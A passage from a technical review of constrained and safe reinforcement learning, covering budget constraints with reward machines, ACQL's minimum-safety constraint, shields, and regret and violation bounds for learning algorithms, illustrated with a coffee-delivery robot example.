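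The number of states grows with the number of different totals that can occur. The coffee agent's costs are 0 or 1, so with B = 3 there are four totals, and its 12 pairs become at most 48 states. Costs such as fuel are harder because every combination of past steps may give a different total. For costs with k bits of precision and runs of H steps, McMahan and Zhu prove an upper bound of H × 2^(k+1) totals. With H = 100 and k = 10, the bound is 204,800 totals for each original state. A second budget of the same kind squares the bound, to about 42 billion.

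Some growth is unavoidable because the problem contains the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. If each step offers one item to take or leave, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, the best policy within the budget packs the most valuable bag. Solving the every-run problem is therefore NP-hard even with one state and two actions, so no algorithm can solve every instance quickly unless P = NP. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. By contrast, a limit on the average cost adds only one constraint to a linear program. However, the difficulty comes from finely graded costs. Most safety rules count events, so a CMDPRM with one small whole-number limit remains easy to solve.

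For finely graded costs, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy for the exact problem and exceeds the budget B by at most ε. If B is a hard limit, the designer can run the same algorithm with B − ε, but the policy may then earn much less, because even a small cut in the budget can sharply lower the best possible return.

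In tests, the exact method took about a minute for runs of only 15 steps. The approximation, when allowed to exceed the budget by up to 10%, took about two seconds for runs of 100 steps. The budget in that timing test was 100 and each step cost at most 1, so no policy could have exceeded the budget and the test measures only speed. In separate tests with budgets of 0.1 and 10, the policies that kept strictly to the budget earned nearly as much reward as those allowed to exceed it slightly.

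Requiring every run to stay within a cost limit usually yields less reward than limiting only the average cost. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues compare the two constraints on a small network of routes with a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. If every run must stay within the limit, the agent always takes the third route and earns 3. If only the average is limited, their method earns an average of 4 by taking each expensive route in a tenth of runs. The comparison understates the difference, because an agent could take an expensive route in half of its runs, for an average cost of 4 and an average reward of 5.5.

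### Constraining the worst moment

Manganaris and colleagues drop the running total. They argue that predicting a sum of future costs is needlessly hard if the designer only wants to know whether the run ever becomes unsafe. Their method, automaton constrained Q-learning (ACQL), gives each step a safety value c that is positive if the current safety condition holds and negative if it fails. The constraint concerns the lowest value in the run:

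E_π [ min_t c_t ] > L

High values are good here, unlike with costs, and Q_c is the expected lowest safety value from now on. The natural choice for the limit is L = 0. The algorithm has four steps:

1. **Translate the specification.** The designer writes the task in signal temporal logic, a version of LTL in which every proposition has a number, such as the distance to an obstacle. Software turns the formula into an automaton. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must reach goal 1 or goal 2 without entering a forbidden region, and then reach goal 3. The automaton has a state for each stage, an accepting state for success and a trap for failure.
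2. **Read off the safety conditions.** The only edge into the trap leaves the starting state and has the label "in the region", so the robot must stay out of the region until it reaches goal 1 or 2. The other edges give the current goals, which the agent receives as an input.
3. **Learn both estimates.** With s′ as the next state, including the automaton state, and π as the current policy, the targets are

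   y_r = r + γ Q_r(s′, π(s′))

   y_c = γ_c min{c, Q_c(s′, π(s′))} + (1 − γ_c) c

4. **Choose an action.** Among the actions with Q_c above L, the agent takes the one with the highest Q_r. If no action passes, it takes the one with the highest Q_c.

In the coffee example, let the constraint values be c = −1 on the carpet and c = 1 elsewhere, with γ_c = 1. After the pick-up, moving right from the coffee square has Q_c = min{1, −1} = −1, so the agent may not do it. Going up has Q_c = 1 and is allowed. Stepping from the carpet into the office later doesn't offset the crossing, because further values can't raise a minimum.

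The safety discount γ_c determines how far ahead the agent can detect a violation. If every step is safe until a certain violation k steps later, Q_c is 1 − 2γ_c^k, and a negative value warns the agent. In the experiments, γ_c started at 0.80, which gives a warning at most three steps before the violation. It rose to at most 0.98, which extends the warning to 34 steps in episodes of 1,000. The agent checks again at every step, so a more distant violation is dangerous only if the warning comes too late to avoid it, as might happen with a heavy vehicle on a slope.

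Manganaris and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to their optimal values with probability one. The proof assumes that the product of environment and automaton has finitely many states and actions, that the learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and that every state has a permitted action. Q_c must also adapt faster than Q_r, and γ_c must approach 1 more slowly than either estimate changes. The theorem does not cover the experiments, because the robots had continuous states, the estimates were neural networks and γ_c stopped at 0.98.

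The proof also treats the limit of Q_c as the expected minimum. This is correct if transitions are deterministic or safety values are only 1 and −1, but otherwise the target can be too high. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle, where the safety value is 0.2, and then reaches open floor, where it is 1. From there, the robot is equally likely to stay clear, with a safety value of 1, or hit something, with a safety value of −0.5. The lowest safety value is 0.2 in half of the runs and −0.5 in the other half, so the expected minimum is −0.15, which violates the constraint. But the target takes the lower of 0.2 and the next state's expected value, 0.25, so it returns 0.2, which satisfies the constraint.

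### How well ACQL works

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged robot, and compared it with two other methods. The Logical Options Framework learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step. CRM with reward shaping ended an episode at the first violation. Every method had five training runs of five million steps, except that the Logical Options Framework had five million steps for each subgoal. The table shows the percentage of 1,000-step test episodes that met the whole specification, in the order point mass, quadcopter, four-legged robot. For the endless loop, success meant at least one full lap and no violation.

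| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 92.5 / 98.8 | 100 / 92.5 / 76.2 | 61.3 / 0 / 2.5 |
| One goal, with a forbidden region | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Two goals, with a region forbidden until the first | 60 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
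| Endless loop, with a forbidden region | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The comparison with the Logical Options Framework is more informative than the one with CRM. The framework did well without a forbidden region and almost always failed with one, which suggests that its penalty didn't work. CRM mostly failed even without a safety rule, so its failures with one are little evidence about the effect of ending runs at a violation. Manganaris and colleagues left out standard safe reinforcement learning methods because these can't handle such tasks without major changes.

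The ACQL paper describes its method as consistently safe, but its table doesn't support that claim for a constraint that must hold on every run. The point mass averages 60% on the fourth task with a standard deviation of 54.8, which is possible only if three of the five trained policies succeeded in every episode and the other two in none. A designer would have to test each trained policy before using it.

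For a trial on hardware, the researchers trained a policy to move a robot arm's gripper to three positions in a storage cabinet without touching the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on the real arm. The simulation matched the cabinet's geometry exactly, and the paper doesn't report how many real runs there were.

Replacing the minimum with a discounted sum of costs cut the success rate on tasks with a forbidden region from 75.4% to 4.6%. The main results imply a higher starting figure of about 88%, if the endless loop is left out as the paper says. The drop is large either way, but the choice of cost limits may have put the sum at a disadvantage. The reported result is the best from limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60. If an unsafe step costs about 1, a limit of 10 allows around ten of them, while a limit of 0 blocks every action whose estimated cost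 is even slightly positive. A limit of 0.5 might have worked much better. Without relabelling failed runs with the goals they happened to reach, success across all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

### What an expected minimum permits

The minimum covers a whole run, but the constraint still averages it over runs. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a step along the top row sends the coffee agent onto the carpet with probability 0.4. If the safety value is 1 off the carpet and −1 on it, the expected minimum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. This is above the limit of 0, so the constraint is satisfied even though 40% of runs are unsafe, the same share as under the original budget.

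If a fraction p of runs is unsafe, the expected minimum is 1 − 2p, so L = 0 permits any p below one half. To keep p below 1%, the designer must set L to 0.98. ACQL's constraint is therefore equivalent to an ordinary budget of d = (1 − L)/2 on the probability of a violation, though its estimate may be easier to learn.

Graded safety values can make the constraint even weaker. If the lowest value is 0.5 in safe runs and −0.1 in unsafe ones, the average stays positive until five runs in six are unsafe. A designer who wants to limit how often violations happen should therefore use only the values 1 and −1.

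In their work on state-wise safety, Zhang and colleagues instead require that the agent never enter an unsafe state from any possible starting state. A budget of 0 on summed cost can also express this requirement. They argue that a single multiplier suits such a constraint badly because it makes the agent too cautious in safe areas while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones. They therefore use a separate multiplier for each state, although a violation can still raise the multipliers for harmless states nearby.

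### Rules about infinite runs

Some rules require something to happen eventually, or again and again forever. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows that with such rules there may be no best policy, even if the agent knows the environment perfectly.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery, makes one delivery every two steps, and must eventually enter a charging room that it can't leave. With γ = 0.9 and the first reward on the second step, making ten deliveries before charging gives a return of about 4.16. Each additional delivery raises the return towards a limit of about 4.74, which the robot can reach only by delivering forever and never charging. Any policy that obeys the rule can therefore be improved by charging later.

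Pure prohibitions don't cause this problem. If the rule is never to enter certain states and some policy can obey it with probability one, an optimal policy exists that needs neither memory nor randomness. For other rules, Zeitler and colleagues prove that a policy can come as close to the best possible return as the designer likes. The agent avoids every state from which it could no longer be sure of obeying the rule. It maximises reward within the remaining states for k steps, then switches to a policy that obeys the rule. If rewards are between 0 and r_max, the loss is at most r_max γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, switching after 65 steps keeps the loss below 0.01. An algorithm can compute such a policy in polynomial time if the environment is known.

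This solution obeys the rule but postpones the required event until it hardly affects the return, which may not be what the designer intended. A deadline such as "charge within 100 steps" avoids the problem. The machine can count the steps and enter a forbidden state if the agent misses the deadline, so an optimal policy exists again.

When training the agent, Zeitler and colleagues subtract a penalty of r_max/((1 − γ)γ^T) from the reward if the agent breaks a safety rule or hasn't met the other requirement by the end of an episode of T steps. Even after discounting, the penalty cancels the largest return the agent could have earned. The agent therefore gains nothing from a policy that is sure to cause a violation, but the penalty, like the finite n in Sauté RL, doesn't rule out policies that cause one rarely.

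They tested the penalty on simulated aircraft that followed a leader and earned reward for using an experimental controller. With PPO, the selected policies met the constraints in every test episode of all three scenarios. CPO's policies met them only in the simplest scenario, though CPO had about a quarter as much training. They reported the most successful policy from each method's training, so the perfect scores don't show how reliably training produces a safe policy. PPO also learned to move a satellite to a new orbit while avoiding an obstacle, using 37% more energy than the theoretical optimum.

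### Shields and what they need to know

A shield blocks unsafe actions while the agent is still learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions. If the agent's preferred action is in the set, the agent takes it. Otherwise, a Q-learning agent takes the allowed action with the highest value.

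A shield can account for violations several steps away, unlike the one-step filter that Quint and colleagues tested. For a rule with no tolerance, software marks every violating pair of environment state and machine state. It then marks any pair from which every action might lead to a marked one, and repeats this until there are no new pairs to mark. The shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked pair. For the robot that needs two squares to stop, the software marks the state one square from the carpet at full speed, so the shield makes the robot brake a square earlier.

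This calculation requires a model of the environment. In the workflow of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the model, computes the risk of every state-action pair, and then blocks the actions that are too risky. The model needs to cover only what matters for safety. For the coffee agent, it must include the floor plan and how each move can go wrong, but not the rewards. Most shielding methods assume that such a model is available, and *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls even that a strong assumption.

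In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace the known model with data from earlier runs or a simulator. For each action, they estimate a range of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and compute the shield for the worst case in that range. They prove that every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation at or below a chosen threshold p, and that the shield allows every policy that stays within this threshold in the worst case. The guarantee also holds during learning, but only with the chosen level of confidence. In their experiments, an agent could break the safety rule when its shield used single estimates of the probabilities.

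Their shield also carries a remaining budget in its state, but the budget is a probability of violation instead of a cost. If p = 0.1 and two branches are equally likely, the agent could accept a risk of 0.2 on one and 0 on the other. It can therefore take more risk in a rarely visited corridor.

A threshold of 0 requires knowing that some outcomes are impossible, which data alone can't show. If a robot has taken 1,000 steps beside the carpet without slipping, a slip probability of 0.3% per step is still plausible. Someone has to state which outcomes are impossible, for instance because a raised edge keeps the wheels off the carpet.

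## What constrained learning guarantees, and on what assumptions

Most shields need a model of the environment, but most of the theory of learning in CMDPs concerns agents that start without one. This theory provides several kinds of guarantee that are easy to confuse. Convergence in the limit means that the policy becomes optimal if training never ends. The theorem for automaton constrained Q-learning is of this type and allows any number of violations during training. A sample-complexity result guarantees that, with high probability, the learner returns a nearly optimal policy after a stated number of episodes, but the agent may exceed the budget many times during training. A regret bound limits the total reward the agent forgoes while learning, and a matching bound limits how far its costs exceed the budget over the same period.

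Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for tabular CMDPs, which have few enough states and actions for the learner to count its visits to each state-action pair. S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. Every episode lasts H steps, costs are undiscounted, and the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed.

### How signed totals hide violations

Let π_k be the policy that the agent follows in episode k, and π∗ the best policy within the budget. The reward regret over K episodes is

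Σ_k [ J_r(π∗) − J_r(π_k) ]

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations:

signed violation = Σ_k [ J_c(π_k) − d ]

positive violation = Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

Suppose the coffee agent has a budget of 0.4 and alternates between policies with expected costs of 0.8 and 0. Over 100 episodes, the signed terms are +0.4 and −0.4, fifty times each, so the signed violation is zero, but the positive violation is 50 × 0.4 = 20. The reward regret is also zero, because the agent earns 0.0684 more than π∗ in the episodes with expected cost 0.8 and 0.0684 less in the others. Both signed measures are therefore zero even though half the episodes use a policy that exceeds the budget. The same happens with the cycling multiplier λ described earlier. Its policies have costs of 1 and 0 that average 0.4, so the signed violation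 over a full cycle is zero, but the positive violation is 24 per 100 policies.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, object to the signed measure because a self-driving car can't make up for earlier crashes by being overly safe in later episodes. The signed measure is adequate for wear on a carpet, where only the total matters. Unlike a signed total, a positive total V also limits the number of bad episodes, since at most V/ε of them can exceed the budget by ε or more.

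Even the positive measure is based on averages. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the policies with costs of 0.8 and 0, its expected cost is 0.4 in every episode and its positive violation is zero, but its deliveries would look much like those of the alternating agent. An agent with "zero violation" in this literature can therefore still cross the carpet in some runs.

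### Learning without violations from a known safe policy

If a total grows in proportion to √K over K episodes, the average per episode shrinks as 1/√K. Ignoring constants, the total after a million episodes is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode.

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of this order for four algorithms. One of them, OptCMDP, keeps the set of all CMDPs consistent with the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. The agent therefore assumes high rewards and low costs wherever it has little data, which makes it explore. OptCMDP and a faster variant solve a linear program before every episode, and their bounds hold for positive violation. The other two algorithms adjust λ, as most practical methods do, and their bounds hold only for signed violation. Efroni and colleagues left open whether methods that adjust λ could do better.

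Optimism about cost leads the agent to break the rule. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the budget. The algorithm follows this policy until the pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. From then on, it follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. With high probability, no episode's policy exceeds the budget, and reward regret grows only as √K. But the regret bound is proportional to 1/g, where g is the margin between the budget and the known policy's cost.

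A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, and keeps the total violation below a constant however long training lasts. This total is signed, so episodes under budget can offset episodes over it. The constant can also be very large, because it includes a number of episodes of order H⁴S³A/g². For the coffee agent, with 12 pairs of square and machine state, four actions, six steps and g = 0.4, that number is about 56 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

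*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduced the regret of learning with no violations to order H^2.5 S√(AK)/g. Its algorithm, DOPE+, estimates the effect of unknown transitions more tightly, so it needs less pessimism to stay safe. Even without a constraint, no algorithm can achieve regret below order H^1.5 √(SAK). If g is of order H, the DOPE+ bound is larger than this limit by a factor of √S. DOPE+ also needs a known safe policy, because the agent starts with no data to judge whether any other policy is safe.

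If the known policy is only just safe, exploration is slow. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build on an algorithm called S-OPS, which makes a random choice before each episode. It follows the known safe policy with probability

q = (w − d) / (w − b)

and otherwise follows an exploratory one. Here b is an upper bound on the safe policy's expected cost, and w is a pessimistic estimate of the exploratory policy's. If w is already within the budget, q is 0. Suppose the exploratory policy always crosses the carpet, so w = 1. If the known policy takes the long route, b = 0 and q = 0.6, so the agent explores in 40% of episodes. If the known policy has a cost of 0.39 instead, q is about 0.98, and the agent explores in fewer than 2%.

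Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safer policy to fall back on. Let ρ be the largest margin by which any policy stays below the budget, which is 0.4 for the coffee agent. MA-OPS stops searching when a pessimistic estimate of its candidate's margin is at least half an optimistic estimate of ρ. With high probability, the random choice also keeps every episode of the search within the budget. The regret falls from order √K/g to order √K/ρ + 1/(gρ). With g = 0.01, ρ = 0.4 and a million episodes, these expressions are 100,000 and 2,750, leaving out the factors for H, S and A. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with this level of safety can improve on the dependence on K, g and ρ, except by logarithmic factors.

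### Learning without a known safe policy

If nobody can supply a safe policy, early violations are hard to avoid, and the aim becomes a small positive total of violations. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bound of this kind for a method that adjusts λ. Both regret and violation are of order K^0.93 over K episodes. For a million episodes, that is about 380,000, or 0.38 per episode, which gives little assurance to a designer with a budget of 0.4.

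CPD-PO, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, achieves √K for both. In each episode it sets λ to 0 if the optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the budget, and to (H + 1)/ρ if it isn't. Safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones, because λ is 0 in safe episodes. For the coffee agent, λ would jump between 0 and 17.5, although the value that balances the two routes is 0.171. Such jumps would destabilize an ordinary learning algorithm, so CPD-PO updates its policy with a method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The designer also has to supply ρ.

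*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) reduces positive violation to a nearly constant total. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the budget in episode t by a margin that shrinks as t^(−1/6), and uses regularisation to stop λ from oscillating. The margin shrinks no faster than the learner's errors, so from some episode on it covers them. The tighter budget reduces reward, and regret grows as K^(5/6). Over a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. The margin also takes a million times as many episodes to shrink tenfold.

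FlexDOME also lets a designer deploy a single policy instead of storing a collection of policies and drawing from it. With suitable fixed settings, its latest policy eventually meets the budget exactly and comes close to the best reward. In experiments on random CMDPs with 20 states, FlexDOME was the only one of three methods to keep violations near zero when the limits were also random. But Zuo, Wang and He multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to speed up learning, so they tested a far smaller margin than their theorem requires.

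CV-OPS, a 2025 algorithm that Zuo and Stradi include in their comparison, needs neither a safe policy nor the value of ρ as input. It can violate the constraints while it searches for a safe policy. Its total positive violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, a factor of about 39 when ρ = 0.4 and 10,000 when ρ = 0.1.

The table leaves out logarithms and the factors for H, S and A. Only OptPess-PrimalDual's violation bound allows cancellation.

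| Algorithm | What the designer supplies | Reward regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | nothing about safety | √K | √K |
| OptPess-LP (2021), DOPE+ (2024) | a safe policy and its cost | √K/g | 0 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual (2021) | the cost of some safe policy | √K/g | constant, signed |
| CPD-PO (2024) | ρ | √K | √K |
| CV-OPS (2025) | nothing about safety | √K/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ |
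| FlexDOME (2026) | ρ | K^(5/6) | nearly constant |
| MA-OPS (2026) | a safe policy and a bound on its cost | √K/ρ + 1/(gρ) | 0 |

Some rules limit every step rather than an episode's expected total. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and Xue, 2026) proposes an algorithm that learns which actions are safe and plans within the part of the environment that may still be safe. Its total violation is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², so it too breaks the rule while learning.

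### How many episodes a good final policy takes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that a learner needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to return a policy that is within ε of the best reward and exceeds the budget by at most ε. This is the same order as in an MDP with no constraint. If the returned policy must not exceed the budget at all, the number rises to the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²). For the coffee agent with ε = 0.1, the two expressions are about 1 million and 233 million. These are worst cases over all CMDPs of that size, and a real coffee agent would surely need far fewer episodes.

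Strict compliance takes so much longer because the learner has to tighten the budget to allow for its own errors, but only slightly, to avoid giving up too much reward. Liu, Li and Yang tighten it by ρε/(2H), about 0.003 for the coffee agent, and estimating an expected cost that precisely takes many runs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári had already proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) that the factor of 1/ρ² is unavoidable for discounted problems, even if the learner can query a simulator in any state.

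The guarantee of no violation covers only the returned policy, which is a random mixture of all the policies used in training. Individual policies in the mixture may exceed the budget as long as the mixture doesn't.

### AlwaysSafe and what it must know

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses a different kind of prior knowledge to avoid violations during training. Its agent starts with a correct model of everything that affects cost but has to learn the rest of the environment. The model merges two states if each action has the same cost in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. For a robot arm that may overheat, the model would include how often the motor has run recently but not where the target is.

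Before each episode, the algorithm solves a linear program with two sets of occupancy variables. The first covers the full states and uses optimistic estimates of the unknown transitions. The second covers the merged states, uses the known model, and is subject to the cost limit. The solution gives an abstract policy and a detailed policy. The abstract policy depends only on the merged state, so the agent can calculate the policy's expected cost from the known model, and the policy is safe from the first episode. The detailed policy depends on the full state and may earn more reward, but it may be unsafe.

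In one example, the agent has a 0.9 probability of reaching a state where a costly action earns a reward, and the budget is 0.1. The best policy takes that action with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. If the data are consistent with any probability of reaching the state between 0.8 and 1, the linear program uses 0.8, which allows the detailed policy to take the action with probability 0.125. The true cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which exceeds the budget. The abstract policy does not distinguish this state from a harmless one, so it takes the action with probability 0.1 in both.

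AlwaysSafe therefore calculates the detailed policy's cost under the worst transition probabilities that the data allow. If the cost is too high, the simplest version falls back on the abstract policy. The best version lowers the budget in steps until it finds a detailed policy that passes, and uses the abstract one only if it finds none. Simão and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy exceeds the budget in any episode. They give no bound on reward regret.

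AlwaysSafe was tested in three small environments, with 100 runs each. Only the version that lowers the budget reached the optimal reward in both environments where the abstract and detailed policies differ. In the third, where the agent has to walk past a cliff, OptCMDP exceeded the budget for hundreds of episodes and AlwaysSafe never did. But every state variable there affects cost, so AlwaysSafe started with the full transition model, which OptCMDP had to learn.

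In a CMDPRM, the known model must include the machine states that affect cost and everything in the environment that influences the relevant events. For the coffee agent, that means the whole floor plan and whether the agent has coffee. If the agent also collects mail and no rule mentions mail, the model can leave the mail out. Separate machines for the task and the rules make it easier to see what the model can leave out.

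### What a known machine changes

None of these papers analyses reward machines, but their bounds apply to the product CMDP because it is an ordinary finite CMDP. The number of states grows from S to S × U, where U is now the number of machine states. This multiplies the sample bound of Liu, Li and Yang and the regret bound of DOPE+ by U. It multiplies the regret bound of OptPess-LP by U^1.5, because that bound contains √(S³). With 1,024 machine states, these factors are 1,024 and 32,768.

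The substitution is valid, but the resulting bounds are probably looser than necessary because they treat the transition probabilities of every pair ⟨s, u⟩ as separate unknowns. In a CMDPRM the designer wrote the machine, so the only unknowns are the environment's own probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which are the same in every machine state. Suppose the agent has moved right from a certain square 1,024 times, once in each machine state. A learner that pools these observations has 1,024 for every pair instead of one, and its typical error is about 32 times smaller because errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations. Pooling, like counterfactual experience, requires that the machine state not stand for something physical that s omits. Planning still has to cover all S × U pairs.

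An agent that knows the machine may still not know the expected cost of an action. The coffee agent knows that stepping onto the carpet with coffee costs 1, but on a slippery floor it has to learn how often a step along the top row ends on the carpet. Liu, Li and Yang assume known costs, but note that their results extend to unknown ones.

### Policies that may not randomise

A designer may prefer a deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, because it is easier to test and explain. Requiring one lowers the coffee agent's best return from 0.797 to 0.729 and makes planning much harder, even when the environment is known. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) reviews the hardness results. Finding the best deterministic policy under one limit on expected cost is NP-hard. With two or more limits, even finding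 a deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard, as it is for limits on every run. Allowing the policy to randomise removes this difficulty for limits on expected cost, but not for limits on the probability of exceeding a budget.

McMahan shows that allowing a policy to exceed the budget slightly makes the problem tractable. McMahan's algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of limits is fixed. It either correctly reports that no policy meets the budget, or returns a policy that exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget.

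For a limit on expected cost, the algorithm gives the agent an allowance b for its future cost. When the agent picks an action with cost c, it also picks an allowance b_s′ for each possible next state, such that

c + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) b_s′ ≤ b

With b = 0.4, no immediate cost and two equally likely next states, the agent could allow itself 0.8 in one and 0 in the other. Choosing the best allowances is as hard as the knapsack problem. The algorithm therefore goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total, which keeps the number of cases small. The same approach can combine different kinds of limit, such as limits on fuel use in every run, average emissions and the probability of excessive wear.

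### Tasks and rules over infinite runs

A robot that patrols a building forever has no final step at which to add up its costs. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) replaces reward and cost with two specifications of infinite runs, one for the task and one for safety, which a designer can write in LTL. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the task specification, but must satisfy the safety specification with probability at least equal to a threshold p.

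In their first example, the agent chooses between two actions. Action a is always safe and reaches a target in half of runs. Action b enters an unsafe state in 40% of runs, but is more likely than a to reach a target safely. If the designer combines task and rule into the single formula "reach a target and always stay safe", the best policy always takes b. This raises the probability of success from 50% to at most 60%, but makes 40% of runs unsafe. If the designer instead adds a separate requirement that at least 90% of runs be safe, the best policy takes b with probability 1/4, so that 1/4 × 40% = 10% of runs are unsafe. No single formula could lead to this policy, because a single formula always has a deterministic optimal policy.

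In a discounted CMDP, an agent can randomise afresh at every step, but this may fail over infinite runs. Suppose a robot can stay in a room or leave it forever. The task is to be in the room infinitely often, and the rule is that the robot must eventually leave for good in at least 90% of runs. If the robot leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, its chance of still being there after 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. With any fixed positive probability of leaving, this chance tends to zero, so the task always fails. If the probability is zero, the robot never leaves, which breaks the rule. The robot can satisfy the rule by randomising once at the start, choosing to leave with probability 0.9 and otherwise to stay forever. It then achieves the task in 10% of runs.

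Wagner and colleagues prove that, in the product of the environment and the two automata, there is always an optimal policy that chooses randomly at the start between two policies that depend only on the current state. If the rule must hold with probability one, the random choice is unnecessary. The example also shows that solving the usual discounted problem with a discount factor closer and closer to 1 needn't lead to the right policy, because each discounted problem has an optimal policy with no memory of an initial choice.

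Their learning algorithm explores until it has visited every state-action pair many times, estimates the transition probabilities and solves a linear program for the estimated model. With probability one, both the violation and the loss in task success tend to zero as the data grow. No finite number of samples can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, even for a single formula with no constraint. For example, a robot that tries to stay in the room will stay forever if its chance of slipping out is zero, but will eventually leave with probability one if that chance is one in a billion per step and it can't return. No fixed amount of data can distinguish a slip probability of zero from every possible positive one. By contrast, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves finite-sample bounds for constraints on long-run averages, under an additional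 assumption about the environment.

A translation from 2024 turns a single formula into a reward machine, and any policy that maximises the machine's average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This is useful because long-run averages are easier to learn. But the approach can fail if the task and the rule are translated into two machines and the agent maximises the average output of one while constraining the other's. Each machine outputs an average of 0 on some runs that satisfy its formula. This is harmless with one formula, because the agent can choose other satisfying runs that earn reward, but with two, the only runs that satisfy both may earn nothing. Suppose one machine rewards only runs that keep taking the shortest route back to a charger, and the other only runs that keep taking the shortest route back to a lookout. A robot that keeps visiting both places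 forever satisfies both formulas but may earn nothing from either machine.

Wagner and colleagues solve this by giving the two machines a shared state. The agent gets extra actions with which it announces the set of states where it will stay forever, and both machines score it based on that choice. The shared state also records every transition seen so far. Even the six-square coffee grid has 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 conceivable transitions, and thus 2¹⁴⁴ conceivable records, so the result is more useful in theory than in practice. The problem doesn't affect the separate task and rule machines of a CMDPRM, because their outputs are the reward and cost that the designer wants to add up, not substitutes for the probability of satisfying a formula.

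In earlier work cited by Wagner and colleagues, Voloshin and colleagues (2022) and Shah and colleagues (2024) maximise discounted reward among the policies most likely to satisfy an LTL rule. The reward can cover goals such as speed or low energy use, which a task formula can't easily express. But this method gives the rule strict priority over the reward. With the rule "never enter the unsafe state", the agent in the first example must always take action a, and the designer can't accept a 10% risk. There may also be no best policy, as in the example of the robot that keeps postponing its charge.

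### Neural networks, missed events and changed buildings

The tabular bounds depend on counting how often the agent visits each state. If the state is a camera image, the agent may never see the same state twice, so the counts stay near zero and the estimates never become precise. Designers can still use pessimistic cost estimates with neural networks, but the tabular bounds no longer apply. Constrained policy optimization has a bound that covers neural networks, but it is too loose to be useful.

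The random choice in S-OPS doesn't require a table, because its safety depends only on the two cost bounds. Suppose the machine outputs a cost only for the first crossing, so that no run can cost more than 1. Suppose also that the designer has a controller that always takes the long route. Then w = 1 and b = 0, and an untrained network could control the robot in 40% of deliveries without raising the expected cost above 0.4. This holds however badly the network behaves, provided that the long route has no cost. The product construction also works without a table, because it doesn't depend on the learner.

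Both depend on the detector reporting events correctly. If it misses one carpet crossing in ten, an agent with a recorded cost of 0.4 actually crosses the carpet in about 44% of deliveries. Missing the coffee pick-up is worse, because the machine stays in u₀ and records no cost for any crossing during the rest of that delivery.

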